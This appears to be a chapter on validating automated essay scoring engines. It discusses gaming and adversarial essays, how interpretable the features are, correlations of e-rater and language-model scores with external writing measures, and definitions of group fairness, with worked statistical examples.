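Developers reply that most test takers write in good faith. They argue that test takers don't bring essay generators into supervised exams, and that a person who understands an engine well enough to fool it may well be a good writer. Attali and Burstein add that on the GMAT, a human also rated every essay, and e-rater flagged suspicious essays instead of scoring them.

This is a reasonable defence of the average score but a weaker one of the engine. The number of people who write in good faith depends partly on what the engine scores highly, and coaching schools can teach students tricks that don't require an essay generator.

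Detection is also harder because most people write in good faith. Suppose one essay in 1,000 is an attempt to cheat, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of honest essays. Among 100,000 essays, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. More than nine in ten of the flagged essays would be honest, so a testing program would have to send them to human raters rather than automatically give them a zero.

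Some odd essays come from students who are struggling, so a program that treated every flagged essay as evidence of cheating would punish some of its weakest writers. Revision Assistant, a classroom program from the education company Turnitin, withholds a score from drafts that seem off-topic or written in bad faith. Mayfield, Adamson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Beyond Automated Essay Scoring* that such drafts can mean that a student has lost interest or is unable to write what the assignment requires. Among 99 students in Texas, the number of unscored drafts helped predict their results on the state test.

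Newer engines that learn their own features can still respond to something other than the quality being tested. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) reports tests of several neural scoring models with essays altered in coherence, factual accuracy, relevance and logic. A few important words largely determined the score. Reordering those words had little effect, as did adding or removing most of the others. A follow-up, *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), describes two faults in such models. An *overstable* model gives nearly the same score after a change that ruins the essay, and an *oversensitive* one changes its score a lot after a trivial edit. The paper also proposes detectors for essays that exploit these faults. Tests with altered essays are especially useful for opaque models because they require no knowledge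 of the features. Researchers now test language-model judges with similar edits.

### Do people need to understand the features?

West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield, who worked for Turnitin, argued in 2018 that an engine can be trustworthy without explicit construct validity. Developers have traditionally defended engines by citing handcrafted features that make sense to testing specialists. The three considered this a poor fit for modern machine learning and for classroom use, so they proposed a different framework for evaluating such engines and applied it to Revision Assistant. Mayfield and colleagues also complain that developers of engines for large exams put defensible features ahead of useful advice to writers.

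Turnitin instead tried to control how teachers used the engine. As Mayfield and Butler explain in *Districtwide Implementations Outperform Isolated Use of Automated Feedback in High School Writing*, teachers could not add their own writing tasks to Revision Assistant. They had to choose from a library in which every task had a fixed rubric and a set of suitable grade levels, so that the engine scored only the kinds of essay it was built for.

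These precautions make sense, and the stakes are low, but the precautions don't show what the engine rewards. Students in a classroom also have more chances to find out than people who take a test once. In five Maryland schools that used Revision Assistant, students wrote an average of between 6 and 14 drafts for each essay they handed in. Their scores rose from draft to draft, and their essays grew by 194 to 788 words. The students may have developed their ideas, or they may have learned that longer drafts score higher. Mayfield and colleagues caution that neither measure is a complete indicator of quality on its own.

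ETS allows opaque models but requires them to agree more closely with human ratings. This is stricter than Turnitin's position and sensible where scores have serious consequences. But closer agreement on ordinary essays is weak evidence of how a model would score an unusual one, so an opaque model also needs more tests with altered and atypical essays.

Developers can sometimes use readable features without losing accuracy. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) cites a 2021 competition to score NAEP responses automatically, in which engines that combined handcrafted features with a language model did slightly better than those that used language models alone. The language model still makes these hybrid engines partly opaque.

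Researchers can also explain an opaque model after training it. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, trained versions of the language model DeBERTa to score school essays on three prompts, with almost 13,000 responses to each. Separate models scored Expression and Conventions, and their scores had a QWK of about 0.78 to 0.89 with human scores. The researchers then used 61 human-readable features of each response to predict DeBERTa's scores. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reproduced 81% to 95% of the variance in the scores of responses not used to train it. Six broad averages of the kind a teacher might use, such as cohesion and grammar, reproduced only 33% to 57%. These percentages measure how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour, which is not available when a language model writes an explanation for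 its own score.

Hemenway and Wolfe also identified the features that mattered most to the random forest and calculated what share of their importance came from features that matched the rubric. The share was 90% to 95% for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions, and the two traits had 75% to 90% of their 20 most important features in common. The Conventions models may have relied little on conventions, or the features may have been too crude to show that they did, since the count of grammatical errors covered only certain mistakes in subject-verb agreement. A single researcher decided which features matched the rubric, so the high figure for Expression needs caution too.

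The readable features are proxies. One that Hemenway and Wolfe's software labelled as word frequency was calculated from word length. If that feature were important, it would not prove that DeBERTa responded to rare words, or even to long ones, because DeBERTa might have responded to something that tends to occur with them. The random forest was trained on ordinary school essays, so it might predict DeBERTa's scores badly for nonsense like BABEL's.

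## Do machine scores relate to other measures of writing as human scores do?

Researchers can know exactly which features a scoring engine uses without knowing whether high scorers write well outside the test. To find out, they need an *external criterion*, a measure of writing skill obtained independently of the ratings of the scored essay. Examples include grades in writing courses and papers that students wrote for a class.

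*Convergent evidence* is a correlation between the scores and other measures of the same construct. *Discriminant evidence* is a weaker correlation with measures of different constructs, so a writing score should correlate more strongly with grades in writing courses than with grades in physics. *Predictive evidence* is a correlation with a later outcome, such as graduation.

### What agreement can hide

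In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) noted that human and machine scores could both depend partly on features that have little to do with good writing. They thought this unlikely, but it can be tested against an external criterion.

The two imaginary machines from earlier, A with its random errors and B with its reward for long words ($0.5L$), can illustrate the problem. Let $T$ now stand for a person's actual writing skill, instead of the average rating. This time, the raters like long words as much as machine B does:

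$$H = T + 0.5L + e$$

$T$ and $L$ each have a variance of 1, and the random errors of machine A and of the raters each have a variance of 0.25. Machine B then correlates at 0.91 with a human rating, and machine A at 0.73. Machine B would therefore look better in any agreement study.

Now suppose that course grades reflect writing skill plus a lot of unrelated noise with a variance of 3. Both machines' scores have a variance of 1.25, so each machine correlates

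$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 4}} = 0.45$$

with the grades. Machine B's lead has disappeared, because it came entirely from a taste that it shares with the raters. This only works if the teachers who give the grades don't have the same taste. If they do, the grades will favour machine B too.

Even then, discriminant evidence can reveal the problem with machine B. Regardless of what the raters and teachers like, an independent measure of $L$ would correlate at 0.45 with machine B's scores and at zero with machine A's.

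### E-rater and the GRE

Powers and colleagues made the fullest early comparison of this kind. They had essays from more than 2,000 prospective graduate students at 26 American colleges and universities. Their main analysis covers about 900 people who each wrote one essay giving their view on an issue and one criticising an argument. Two trained raters scored every essay.

The students also handed in two papers from their undergraduate courses. The researchers asked for one typical paper and one slightly weaker one, because students in earlier research had tended to send their best work. Trained raters graded these papers from 1 to 6, and the researchers also recorded the professors' grades. The other indicators were grade averages (overall, in the student's main subject, and in courses with a lot of writing) and four kinds of self-report. Students compared their writing with that of their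 peers, rated their success with different kinds of writing and with processes such as revising, and listed accomplishments such as a published letter to the editor.

E-rater normally needed at least 250 scored essays per prompt for training, but the researchers had between 101 and 149. They therefore trained e-rater on all but one of the essays on a prompt, had it score the remaining essay, and repeated this for every essay. The resulting scores exactly matched a single rater's 48% of the time, compared with 68% between two raters.

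The table shows how six of the nine indicators correlated with the average score on the two essays.

| Indicator | One rater | Two raters | E-rater | One rater and e-rater | Two raters and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course papers, graded by trained raters | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Grades in writing courses | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Comparison with peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
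| Course papers, graded by professors | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Grades in main subject | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Writing accomplishments | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

E-rater scores had lower correlations than two raters' scores with eight of the nine indicators, and at least half of the differences were statistically significant. E-rater came closer to a single rater. Its median correlation across all nine indicators was 0.16, compared with 0.18 for one rater and 0.20 for two.

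There is also some discriminant evidence. Scores from two raters correlated 0.34 with grades in writing courses and 0.14 with grades in the main subject. E-rater scores showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, correlating 0.27 with writing grades and 0.13 with main-subject grades.

The results for combined scores matter most for how ETS later used e-rater. Replacing the second rater with e-rater barely changed the correlation with grades in writing courses, but it lowered the correlation with the independently graded papers from 0.38 to 0.33. Adding e-rater to two raters also lowered the correlation with those papers slightly, to 0.36.

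The graded papers may put e-rater at a slight disadvantage. Trained raters produced both the human GRE scores and the paper grades, so they may have looked for some of the same things in both. When professors graded the same papers, the gap in correlation between two raters and e-rater shrank from 0.14 to 0.04. But professors in different courses also have different standards, which would lower the correlations for both human and e-rater scores.

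E-rater did worst at the ends of the scale. Of the 38 students the human raters put in the top score group, 69% had a 5 or 6 on their typical course paper, compared with 29% of the 20 students e-rater put there. These percentages are rough because the groups are small, but graduate schools are likely to care about identifying their strongest applicants.

### Why did e-rater do worse?

Powers and colleagues suggest several reasons. E-rater may have captured less of what the indicators reflect. It also relied on specific features, and broader groups of features might have been more stable. For each prompt, it usually kept about 8 to 12 of the 50 to 60 available features, and with fewer than 150 essays, some of those could have looked useful by chance.

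The researchers tried to check whether the shortage of training essays was the cause. For two of the 40 prompts, they had enough essays from another project. E-rater's correlations were higher on these prompts for some indicators, but the human raters' correlations were too, so the comparison couldn't show whether the shortage mattered.

Powers and colleagues also point to the narrower spread of e-rater's scores. Its standard deviations were 0.9 on the issue essays and 0.8 on the argument essays, compared with 1.1 and 1.0 for the raters. They expected that stretching e-rater's scores to match would have reduced the gap somewhat. But multiplying all the scores by the same number would leave every correlation unchanged. Stretching could help indirectly, for instance if developers did it before rounding to whole points, which would preserve more of the differences between essays.

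Art Young, a writing teacher who reviewed a draft of the report, doubted that this kind of evidence would convince his colleagues. He objected that a computer cannot judge whether a writer connects with human readers. The study has some bearing on his objection, because the gap between e-rater and two human raters was largest when their scores were compared with the grades that people gave course papers for the study.

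### Why are all the correlations so low?

Even two trained raters reached only 0.38, which may seem a poor result for a writing test. One reason is that the criteria are unreliable too. The grades for a student's two course papers correlated only 0.40 with each other, which gives the pair together an estimated reliability of 0.57. ETS's correction for errors in human ratings, division by the square root of the reliability, works for a criterion too:

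$$\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.57}} \approx 0.50, \qquad \frac{0.24}{\sqrt{0.57}} \approx 0.32$$

Correcting for the criterion's unreliability raises both correlations, but e-rater's is still only 63% of the raters'. An unreliable criterion lowers the correlations for all scores by the same proportion, so it cannot explain why one scoring method has a lower correlation than another. Powers and colleagues reported the uncorrected values.

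The test scores contain random errors as well. Suppose that the essay scores had a reliability of 0.70 and that timed essays and course papers measured exactly the same skill. The correlation between them still could not be expected to exceed

$$\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.57} = 0.63$$

The skills differ, since a student can spend weeks on a course paper, look things up and ask a friend to read it. People who plan to go to graduate school also tend to have fairly good grades already, and correlations are lower when grades vary less. *Comparability of students' writing performance on TOEFL iBT* (2019) compares the TOEFL writing scores of 103 international students with their instructors' ratings in required writing courses and likewise reports moderate correlations.

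Unreliability does not explain every low correlation, though. The list of writing accomplishments had the highest reliability that Powers and colleagues report for any indicator, 0.84, but the weakest relation to the essays. Correcting for unreliability raises its correlation with the two raters' scores only from 0.07 to 0.08. Publishing a letter to the editor, for example, probably depends more on ambition and opportunity than on skill.

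Correlations of this size can still show that an engine is worse than human raters if the sample is large and both sets of scores come from the same essays. They are much less useful for showing that two scores measure the same thing. If grammar and argument were unrelated skills, a grammar score and an argument score could each correlate 0.30 with course grades and still be uncorrelated with each other. A similar pattern of correlations across many different indicators is therefore more convincing than a similar correlation with one. Powers and colleagues found such a pattern, in which the indicators most closely related to the human scores tended to be the ones most closely related to e-rater's.

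### Comparisons with other test scores

Comparing essay scores with other parts of the same exam is easier, because the testing program already has those results. In a 1997 conference paper that Powers and colleagues summarise, Petersen made this comparison for the scoring software that Ellis Page had developed. She used essays from the GRE and from Praxis, a set of tests for prospective teachers. On the Praxis essays, the software agreed with raters more closely (median correlation 0.72) than the raters agreed with each other (0.65).

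*Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) later made a similar comparison with a newer e-rater and far more data, up to 3,000 essays for each of 252 GRE prompts. The table shows results for the generic version of e-rater, which uses one model per task.

| Essay | Other test | Human score | Machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis, Petersen | Writing (editing and finding errors) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
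| | Reading | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| | Mathematics | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GRE, Petersen | Verbal | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| | Analytical | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| | Quantitative | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| GRE issue essay, Attali and colleagues | Verbal | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| | Quantitative | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GRE argument essay, Attali and colleagues | Verbal | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| | Quantitative | 0.22 | 0.27 |

In Petersen's data, Page's program agreed better with raters, but its scores did not correlate consistently better with other tests. Its correlation was higher only for the Praxis writing test, which asked people to edit sentences and find errors, and the difference was 0.02. Critics had long complained that machine-scored essays measured little more than such tests already did. The difference is too small to confirm that complaint, but it does not help the case for machine scoring.

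In the results from Attali and colleagues, e-rater has a higher correlation than a single rater in every row, possibly because a single rater makes more random errors. If that were the only difference, all of e-rater's correlations should be higher by the same proportion. On the issue essay, however, its correlation with the verbal test is 4% higher than the rater's, while its correlation with the quantitative test is twice as high. E-rater's scores must therefore partly reflect something related to mathematical ability that the raters mostly ignored or offset. This flaw is small, since the correlation with the quantitative test is still only 0.14, but researchers who looked only for high correlations would have counted the increase as a success.

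The same study compared scores across the two GRE tasks. E-rater's score for the argument essay correlated 0.69 with the person's issue essay score, compared with 0.62 for a human rater's score. Developers could train an engine to make this kind of prediction. *Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test* (Haberman, 2011) discusses having e-rater predict the ratings a person would get on a parallel version of the test, instead of the ratings of the same essays. Quirks that affected the rating of only one essay would not help an engine trained this way, but any irrelevant writing habit that raters reward every time still would.

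### A machine that predicted knowledge better than raters did

Machine scores sometimes track an outside criterion clearly better than human scores do. In *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?*, Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997) asked 94 students at the University of Colorado to write about 250 words on the human heart. Two professional readers from ETS scored the essays from 1 to 5 for how much correct knowledge they conveyed. The criterion was a 40-point short-answer test that the students also took on the same topic.

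The machine used *latent semantic analysis*, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, according to the passages in which it occurs. Landauer and colleagues built the vectors from 27 encyclopedia articles about the heart and circulation. An essay's vector was the average of the vectors of its words, so their order made no difference. The similarity of two texts with vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

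$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The researchers measured quality in two ways. In the first, the machine found the ten essays most similar to the one it was scoring and averaged their human scores, giving more weight to closer matches. In the second, it measured the essay's similarity to a section of a college biology textbook, so it needed no human scores for this step. Both methods also used the length of the essay's vector, which the researchers interpreted as the amount of relevant information.

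| Source of the score | Correlation with the readers' average | Correlation with the short-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| ETS readers | – | 0.70 |
| Machine, using similar essays | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Machine, using the textbook | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The study had only 94 students, so the textbook method's lead over the readers could be due to chance. Even a tie would be impressive, because the method did not copy the readers' judgements of quality. It measured what the students knew at least as well as the readers did, but looking only at agreement would have made it seem an imperfect imitation of them.

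The result supports using the machine to assess knowledge of the heart, which Landauer and colleagues set out to study, but it is not evidence that the machine can assess writing. A student could put the right words in a jumbled order and get the same score. On a writing test, a very high correlation with a biology test would be a warning that the score depended too much on students' knowledge of the topic.

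### From course papers to college outcomes

Sara Cushing Weigle's 2011 TOEFL study, *Validation of Automated Scores of TOEFL iBT Tasks Against Nontest Indicators*, is closer in design to the GRE study. It found that e-rater and human scores had similar correlations with students' assessments of their own writing, their instructors' assessments, and independent ratings of writing the students had done outside the test. Together with the GRE results, this suggests that e-rater's disadvantage was not inevitable, although the two studies involved different tests, writers and versions of the engine.

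Other researchers have looked for links with students' later outcomes. In a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), Jill Burstein and colleagues describe earlier work in which students who scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of vocabulary choice had college grades 0.20 standard deviations higher. The chapter itself examines dropout at six American universities. Students provided coursework, a standardised test essay or both, and the researchers followed their enrolment for three to five semesters. A program calculated 36 features of the writing, which the researchers combined into six broader measures.

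They then estimated how each measure related to the risk that a student who was still enrolled would drop out in the next period. Students whose test essays scored one standard deviation higher on vocabulary sophistication had a 16% lower risk. When the researchers controlled for school grades and admission test scores, the estimate fell to 14% and was no longer statistically significant. More everyday, personal language in coursework was associated with a 28% higher risk, and in test essays with a 27% higher risk. Argumentation, organization, sentence structure and control of English conventions had no clear relation to dropout.

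These results are for individual features, so they do not validate any essay score. Dropout is also an indirect measure of writing skill, because students leave college for reasons such as money and family. An engine could predict dropout better by picking up signs of a student's background, which would make its scores more useful for finding students who need support but less valid as measures of writing.

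### Outside measures and language models

In 2000, Powers and colleagues could cite only a few studies of this kind, and such studies seem to be even rarer for essay scores from large language models. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026) reviews 52 studies, published from 2022 to 2025, on the use of language models to assess second-language writing or speaking. Of these, 42 compared the model's scores with human scores, 11 directly examined whether the scores represented the intended construct, and 9 examined fairness. The review has no separate category for relations with outside measures. Some of the 52 studies may have examined such relations, but this type of evidence was evidently not common.

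Part of the problem is that researchers use older validity terms to describe agreement with human raters. *Testing Standards for AI-based Scores in Automated Essay Scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) mentions relations with external variables, but its proposed protocol tests convergent validity by comparing the model's scores with human ratings, and it gives human ratings as an example of an external criterion. Ratings of the same essays cannot serve as an external criterion for an engine trained to reproduce them.

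In *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) applied 11 scoring systems, most of them using language models, to 668 answers that students had written about medical topics. Seven people had rated the answers on detailed criteria, and the researchers used the average ratings to sort the answers into performance levels. A program that combined the systems' scores could reproduce these levels almost perfectly, and Baumartz and colleagues conclude that such systems could partly replace human raters. But the study had no outside measure of the students' knowledge, such as Landauer's short-answer test, so it cannot show whether students who wrote higher-scoring answers knew more medicine.

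*Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026) uses a more demanding design, the *multitrait-multimethod* study, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. Researchers measure several traits with several methods. Scores for the same trait should correlate across methods, and more strongly than scores for different traits. Here, the traits were three skills people need to reason with generative AI, and the methods were three language-model graders. Grades for the same skill from different graders had an average correlation of 0.49. Grades for different skills correlated only 0.08 within a grader and 0.06 across graders.

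This is good evidence that the graders did not just give each person one general mark across all skills. If they had all rewarded long answers on every skill, for example, the grades for different skills would have correlated more strongly. But the graders were three language models, which are fairly similar methods. They could all score the same stock phrases as good judgement, which would raise the correlation of 0.49 used as convergent evidence. A test of the same skill graded without a language model would be a stronger check.

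## Are machine scores fair to different groups of writers?

A scoring engine can agree well with human raters overall and still give one group scores that are too high or too low. In educational measurement, a test is fair if score differences reflect only differences in the skills it is meant to measure. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) draw on this definition in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* and write that a fair engine should not add irrelevant differences between groups or disadvantage any group compared with human scoring.

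Scores can be fair in this sense even when group averages differ. If one group has had better teaching and writes better, accurate scores will reflect that. ETS lets each testing program choose which groups to compare, such as test takers from different countries, test centres or demographic groups. Madnani and Cahill (2018) point out in *Automated Scoring* that the 2014 *Standards* also call for validity evidence on relevant subgroups whenever a test requires scoring constructed responses.

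### How bias gets into the scores

Bias can come from the human ratings. If raters mark down phrases that are normal in Indian English, an engine trained on their ratings will probably learn to do the same. Bias can also come from the features the engine measures. E-rater checks for word pairs that are rare in edited text, so it might count one of those phrases as an error even if the raters accept it.

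The mix of training essays affects fairness because regression minimises the total error. A group that supplies 2% of the essays has little influence on the weights, even if different weights would suit its writing better. Giving a relevant feature too much weight can also cause bias. For example, if one group writes longer essays than another group of equal skill, an engine that overweights length will favour the first group.

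Overall statistics barely change when such problems affect a small group. Suppose true scores have a variance of 1 and an engine scores 5% of test takers half a point too high. This adds 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0125 to the mean squared error, so PRMSE falls by only about 0.01. The overall standardized mean difference (SMD) rises by about 0.02. Neither change would worry a developer, even though half a standard deviation is a large advantage for those test takers.

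### The standard check and its weaknesses

Testing programs calculate the standardized mean difference between machine and human scores separately for each group. Under Williamson and colleagues' 2012 framework, its absolute value must be below 0.10 in every group, a stricter limit than the 0.15 allowed for all test takers together.

In a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's 2023 book, Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey of ETS explain that under the framework, developers should also compare groups on how closely machine and human scores are related, how reliable the test scores are, and how well the machine scores predict an outside criterion. But only the comparison of means has a numerical limit, and in their experience people use it most. It was the only fairness check that the 2021 competition to score NAEP responses required.

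The check is unreliable for small groups. Suppose that machine and human scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.75. In units of their standard deviation, the gap between the two scores for an essay then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.75)} = 0.71$$

With 50 essays, the standard error of the average gap is 0.71/√50, or 0.10, so an engine with no bias would fail about a third of the time. With 1,000 essays, it would almost never fail.

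The check also treats human ratings as correct. If raters underrate a group and the engine copies them, the group's SMD is zero, while an engine that scored the group accurately would fail. Johnson and McCaffrey, whose methods rely on the same assumption, want testing programs to check the raters first, for example with responses that experts have already scored. That comparison would miss any bias the experts share with the raters.

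### E-rater and test takers from China

The best-known group differences are in e-rater's scores. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared these scores with human ratings by gender, ethnicity and country. The averages were almost identical for most groups, but e-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher scores than people did. It gave Arabic and Hindi speakers relatively lower scores.

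The Chinese language alone does not explain the difference well, because Bridgeman and colleagues did not find it on the GRE for test takers from Taiwan. On the TOEFL, however, e-rater also tended to inflate scores for students from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. Some of these students may have memorized well-structured paragraphs that did not fit the topic, which human raters easily noticed. Such paragraphs would do well on e-rater's measures of grammar, organization and length.

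The human ratings may be part of the problem too. Bennett and Zhang reported that two raters' scores were much less closely correlated for GRE essays from China than for GRE essays overall. Low correlations can mean that the essays were similar in quality or that raters disagreed about how to treat memorised text. Barkaoui and Woodworth report that Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that e-rater combined features differently from raters and seemed less severe on language.

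Ramineni and Williamson say that these differences did not adversely affect examinees' GRE scores because ETS used e-rater only to check the human ratings. The e-rater score did not count towards the result, but a large enough discrepancy with the human rating triggered a further review.

### Different definitions of fairness

An engine can fail the standard check without treating any group differently. Loukina and colleagues showed this with 26,710 spoken answers from an English test. The speakers were divided equally among six native languages, and raters had scored their answers from 1 to 4. The same reasoning applies to essays.

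The researchers built several artificial scoring models and calculated each group's SMD after standardising the human and machine scores. German speakers had the highest human scores and Japanese speakers the lowest.

| What the model used | Correlation with human scores | SMD, German speakers | SMD, Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.00 | −0.78 | 0.63 |
| Human score plus random noise | 0.83 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
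| Only the speaker's home country and test location | 0.44 | 0.93 | −0.70 |

The random model gives every group roughly the same average. German speakers' human scores were 0.78 standard deviations above the overall average, so they lose that entire lead. The model with a correlation of 0.83 preserves 83% of the lead and loses the remaining 0.13, so it fails the 0.10 check for German speakers, although it adds the same kind of noise to everyone's scores. When the researchers used a sample in which all six groups had the same distribution of human scores, the gaps for this model fell below 0.02. To fix such a model, developers would need to make it more accurate in general, especially at the ends of the scale, and looking for something peculiar in how it handles German speakers wouldn't help.

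Loukina and colleagues distinguish three definitions of fairness:

- **Overall score accuracy:** the machine's errors are equally large in every group.
- **Overall score difference:** no group gets consistently higher or lower scores from the machine than from people.
- **Conditional score difference:** people with the same proficiency get the same machine scores on average, whatever their group.

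They then tested three versions of a real speech-scoring engine. The table shows how much of the variation in its errors native language explained under each definition, so lower numbers mean fairer scoring.

| Version | Correlation with human scores | Overall accuracy | Overall difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with 77 features | 0.71 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each language | 0.72 | 0.3% | Not significant | 13.5% |
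| One model with the 34 features least related to native language | 0.67 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The separate models are the fairest by overall difference and the least fair by conditional difference. They match each group's average because they use native language to decide the score, so identical answers from people with different native languages could get different scores. Loukina and colleagues say that equal overall accuracy might be enough if nobody compares scores across countries, but that conditional differences would be unacceptable in a high-stakes international test. This seems right, since a university that compares applicants from Germany and Japan needs a score to mean the same thing for both.

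Which group benefits can depend on the definition of fairness. Relative to their human scores, German speakers got 0.11 points less from the 77-feature model than Spanish speakers did. But among people with the same human score, German speakers got 0.16 points more than Spanish speakers.

### Comparing writers with equal true scores

The conditional comparison has a flaw of its own, because two people with the same human rating do not necessarily have the same proficiency. Suppose that one group of writers has an average true score of 3 and another an average of 4, and that ratings have a reliability of 0.7 within each group. The expected true score of an essay with rating $H$ from a group $g$ with average $\mu_g$ is

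$$E(T \mid H, g) = \mu_g + 0.7\,(H - \mu_g)$$

For essays rated 3.5, this gives

$$3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 3.35 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 3.65$$

A rating of 3.5 is high for the weaker group, so error is more likely to have raised it than lowered it. The same rating is low for the stronger group, so error is more likely to have lowered it. A machine that returned every true score exactly would therefore score the stronger group 0.30 higher than the weaker group at the same rating, which would make it look biased.

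This could explain part of the result for the speech-scoring engine. Two raters' scores on those answers correlated at only 0.66, and the researchers deliberately ignored errors in the human scores. German speakers had higher average human ratings than Spanish speakers, and their machine scores seemed too high when human ratings were equal. Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers had lower average ratings, and their machine scores seemed too low. An unbiased machine would also produce differences in these directions.

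Johnson and McCaffrey therefore propose comparing writers with equal *true* scores. They call this *separation* fairness: once the true score is known, the writer's group should tell us nothing more about the machine score. Nobody can observe true scores, but developers can correct for rating errors if people have rated some of the responses twice. One method is *errors-in-variables regression*. In the example, ordinary regression estimates the difference between groups at equal ratings as

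$$(\bar{M}_2 - \bar{M}_1) - b\,(\bar{H}_2 - \bar{H}_1)$$

where $b$ is the increase in the machine score for each extra point of human rating within a group. For the perfect machine, $b$ is 0.7, because 30% of the variance in ratings is noise. The estimate is 1 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.30. Errors-in-variables regression divides $b$ by the reliability, which gives 0.7/0.7 = 1, and the false bias disappears.

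The correction can also reveal bias that ordinary regression misses. If the machine deducted 0.30 from every essay by the stronger group, the groups' average machine scores would differ by 0.70. Ordinary regression would estimate the bias as 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, but the corrected version would detect the deduction.

Equal treatment at the same true score can conflict with another reasonable requirement, which Johnson and McCaffrey call *sufficiency*. It requires that writers from different groups who get the same machine score have the same true score on average. Suppose a machine makes random errors as large as the raters' in the example. It satisfies separation because it treats equally good essays alike. But among the essays it scores 3.5, the expected true score is again 3.35 for one group and 3.65 for the other. A university that admitted everyone with a 3.5 would get better writers, on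 average, from the second group. The two requirements would not conflict if the groups had the same distribution of true scores or the machine made no errors.

Johnson and McCaffrey prefer separation because it matches how testing programs already look for biased test questions. They reject a third definition, *independence*, which requires every group to have the same distribution of machine scores. If groups really differ in skill, independence would be unfair to the better writers.

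### Tracing a difference to its cause

Once developers find a difference, they can look for the features behind it. A feature shows *differential feature functioning* when its average value differs between groups of people with the same score. For example, if Korean and Spanish speakers with the same score differ in average word length, an engine that gives higher scores for longer words may favour one group.

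Johnson and McCaffrey demonstrate a fairness check that uses true scores. They trained a deliberately simple engine to score American middle school students' answers about a reading passage. It based its scores on the pairs of letters in each answer. One question, scored on a four-point scale, asked which of two positions was more persuasive. On that question, the engine gave Asian students about 0.22 points more than American Indian and Alaska Native students with the same true scores.

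Four of the five letter pairs that contributed most to this gap came from words in the question, such as "two" and "persuasive". Asian students repeated the question's wording more often. They also used more distinct letter pairs, 127 on average compared with 82. The engine gave more pairs a positive weight than a negative one, so using more pairs was by itself worth about 0.07 points.

Such a difference is not necessarily bias. A student who repeats the question may be padding the answer or addressing the task directly, and someone who knows the subject has to judge which. The method can also miss a problem. If every feature favours the same group by the same amount, and developers compare students with equal machine scores, no single feature stands out.

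Johnson and McCaffrey retrained the engine with a penalty for group differences, which removed most of the gap but lowered PRMSE from 0.62 to about 0.60. The procedure also changes the weights regardless of what the features mean, and an engine adjusted for ethnicity could become less fair by gender. Because the PRMSE is so low, they suggest that it might be best not to use the engine for that question.

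### Essays scored by language models

In 2018, Madnani and Cahill wrote that language-technology researchers rarely discussed bias in automated scores, partly because public sets of essays lacked demographic data. A later paper, *Testing Standards for AI-based Scores in Automated Essay Scoring*, calls for AI scores to be accurate enough in every relevant group, about equally accurate across groups, and not systematically higher or lower than human scores in any of them. However, its own data still lacked the demographic information needed to test this.

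ETS researchers Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang did have such information when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. According to The Hechinger Report, they gave it 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, with the same six-point scoring guide that human raters had used but no scored examples. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 and the raters' averaged 3.7. For Asian American students, GPT-4o's average was about 1.1 points below the raters' (3.2 versus 4.3), while for white, Black and Hispanic students it was about 0.9 points below. Johnson and Zhang considered the extra gap for Asian American students too large to ignore, but could not explain it.

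Asian American students were also the strongest writers in the sample, and GPT-4o rarely gave top scores, awarding three 6s where the raters awarded 732. The Asian American students' lead over the overall average shrank from 0.6 points to 0.4, much as German speakers' lead shrank in the speech simulation. A model that pulled everyone's scores towards the middle could produce this gap even if it gave equally good essays the same score. The students would still lose part of their lead, but the remedy would be to fix how the model uses the scale.

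The direction of the difference also varies by engine. The Hechinger Report notes that a 2021 system based on BERT, an earlier language model, gave Asian American students higher scores than human raters did on a reading test. Passing a fairness check is therefore weak evidence that an engine's successor will be fair.

The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* likewise found that ChatGPT gave too many scores near the average. It calls demographic bias minimal, though Black students got moderately lower scores than Asian and Pacific Islander students. A gap between two groups' machine scores is evidence of bias only if it differs from the gap in their true scores. In the ETS sample, human raters also gave Asian American students the highest average.

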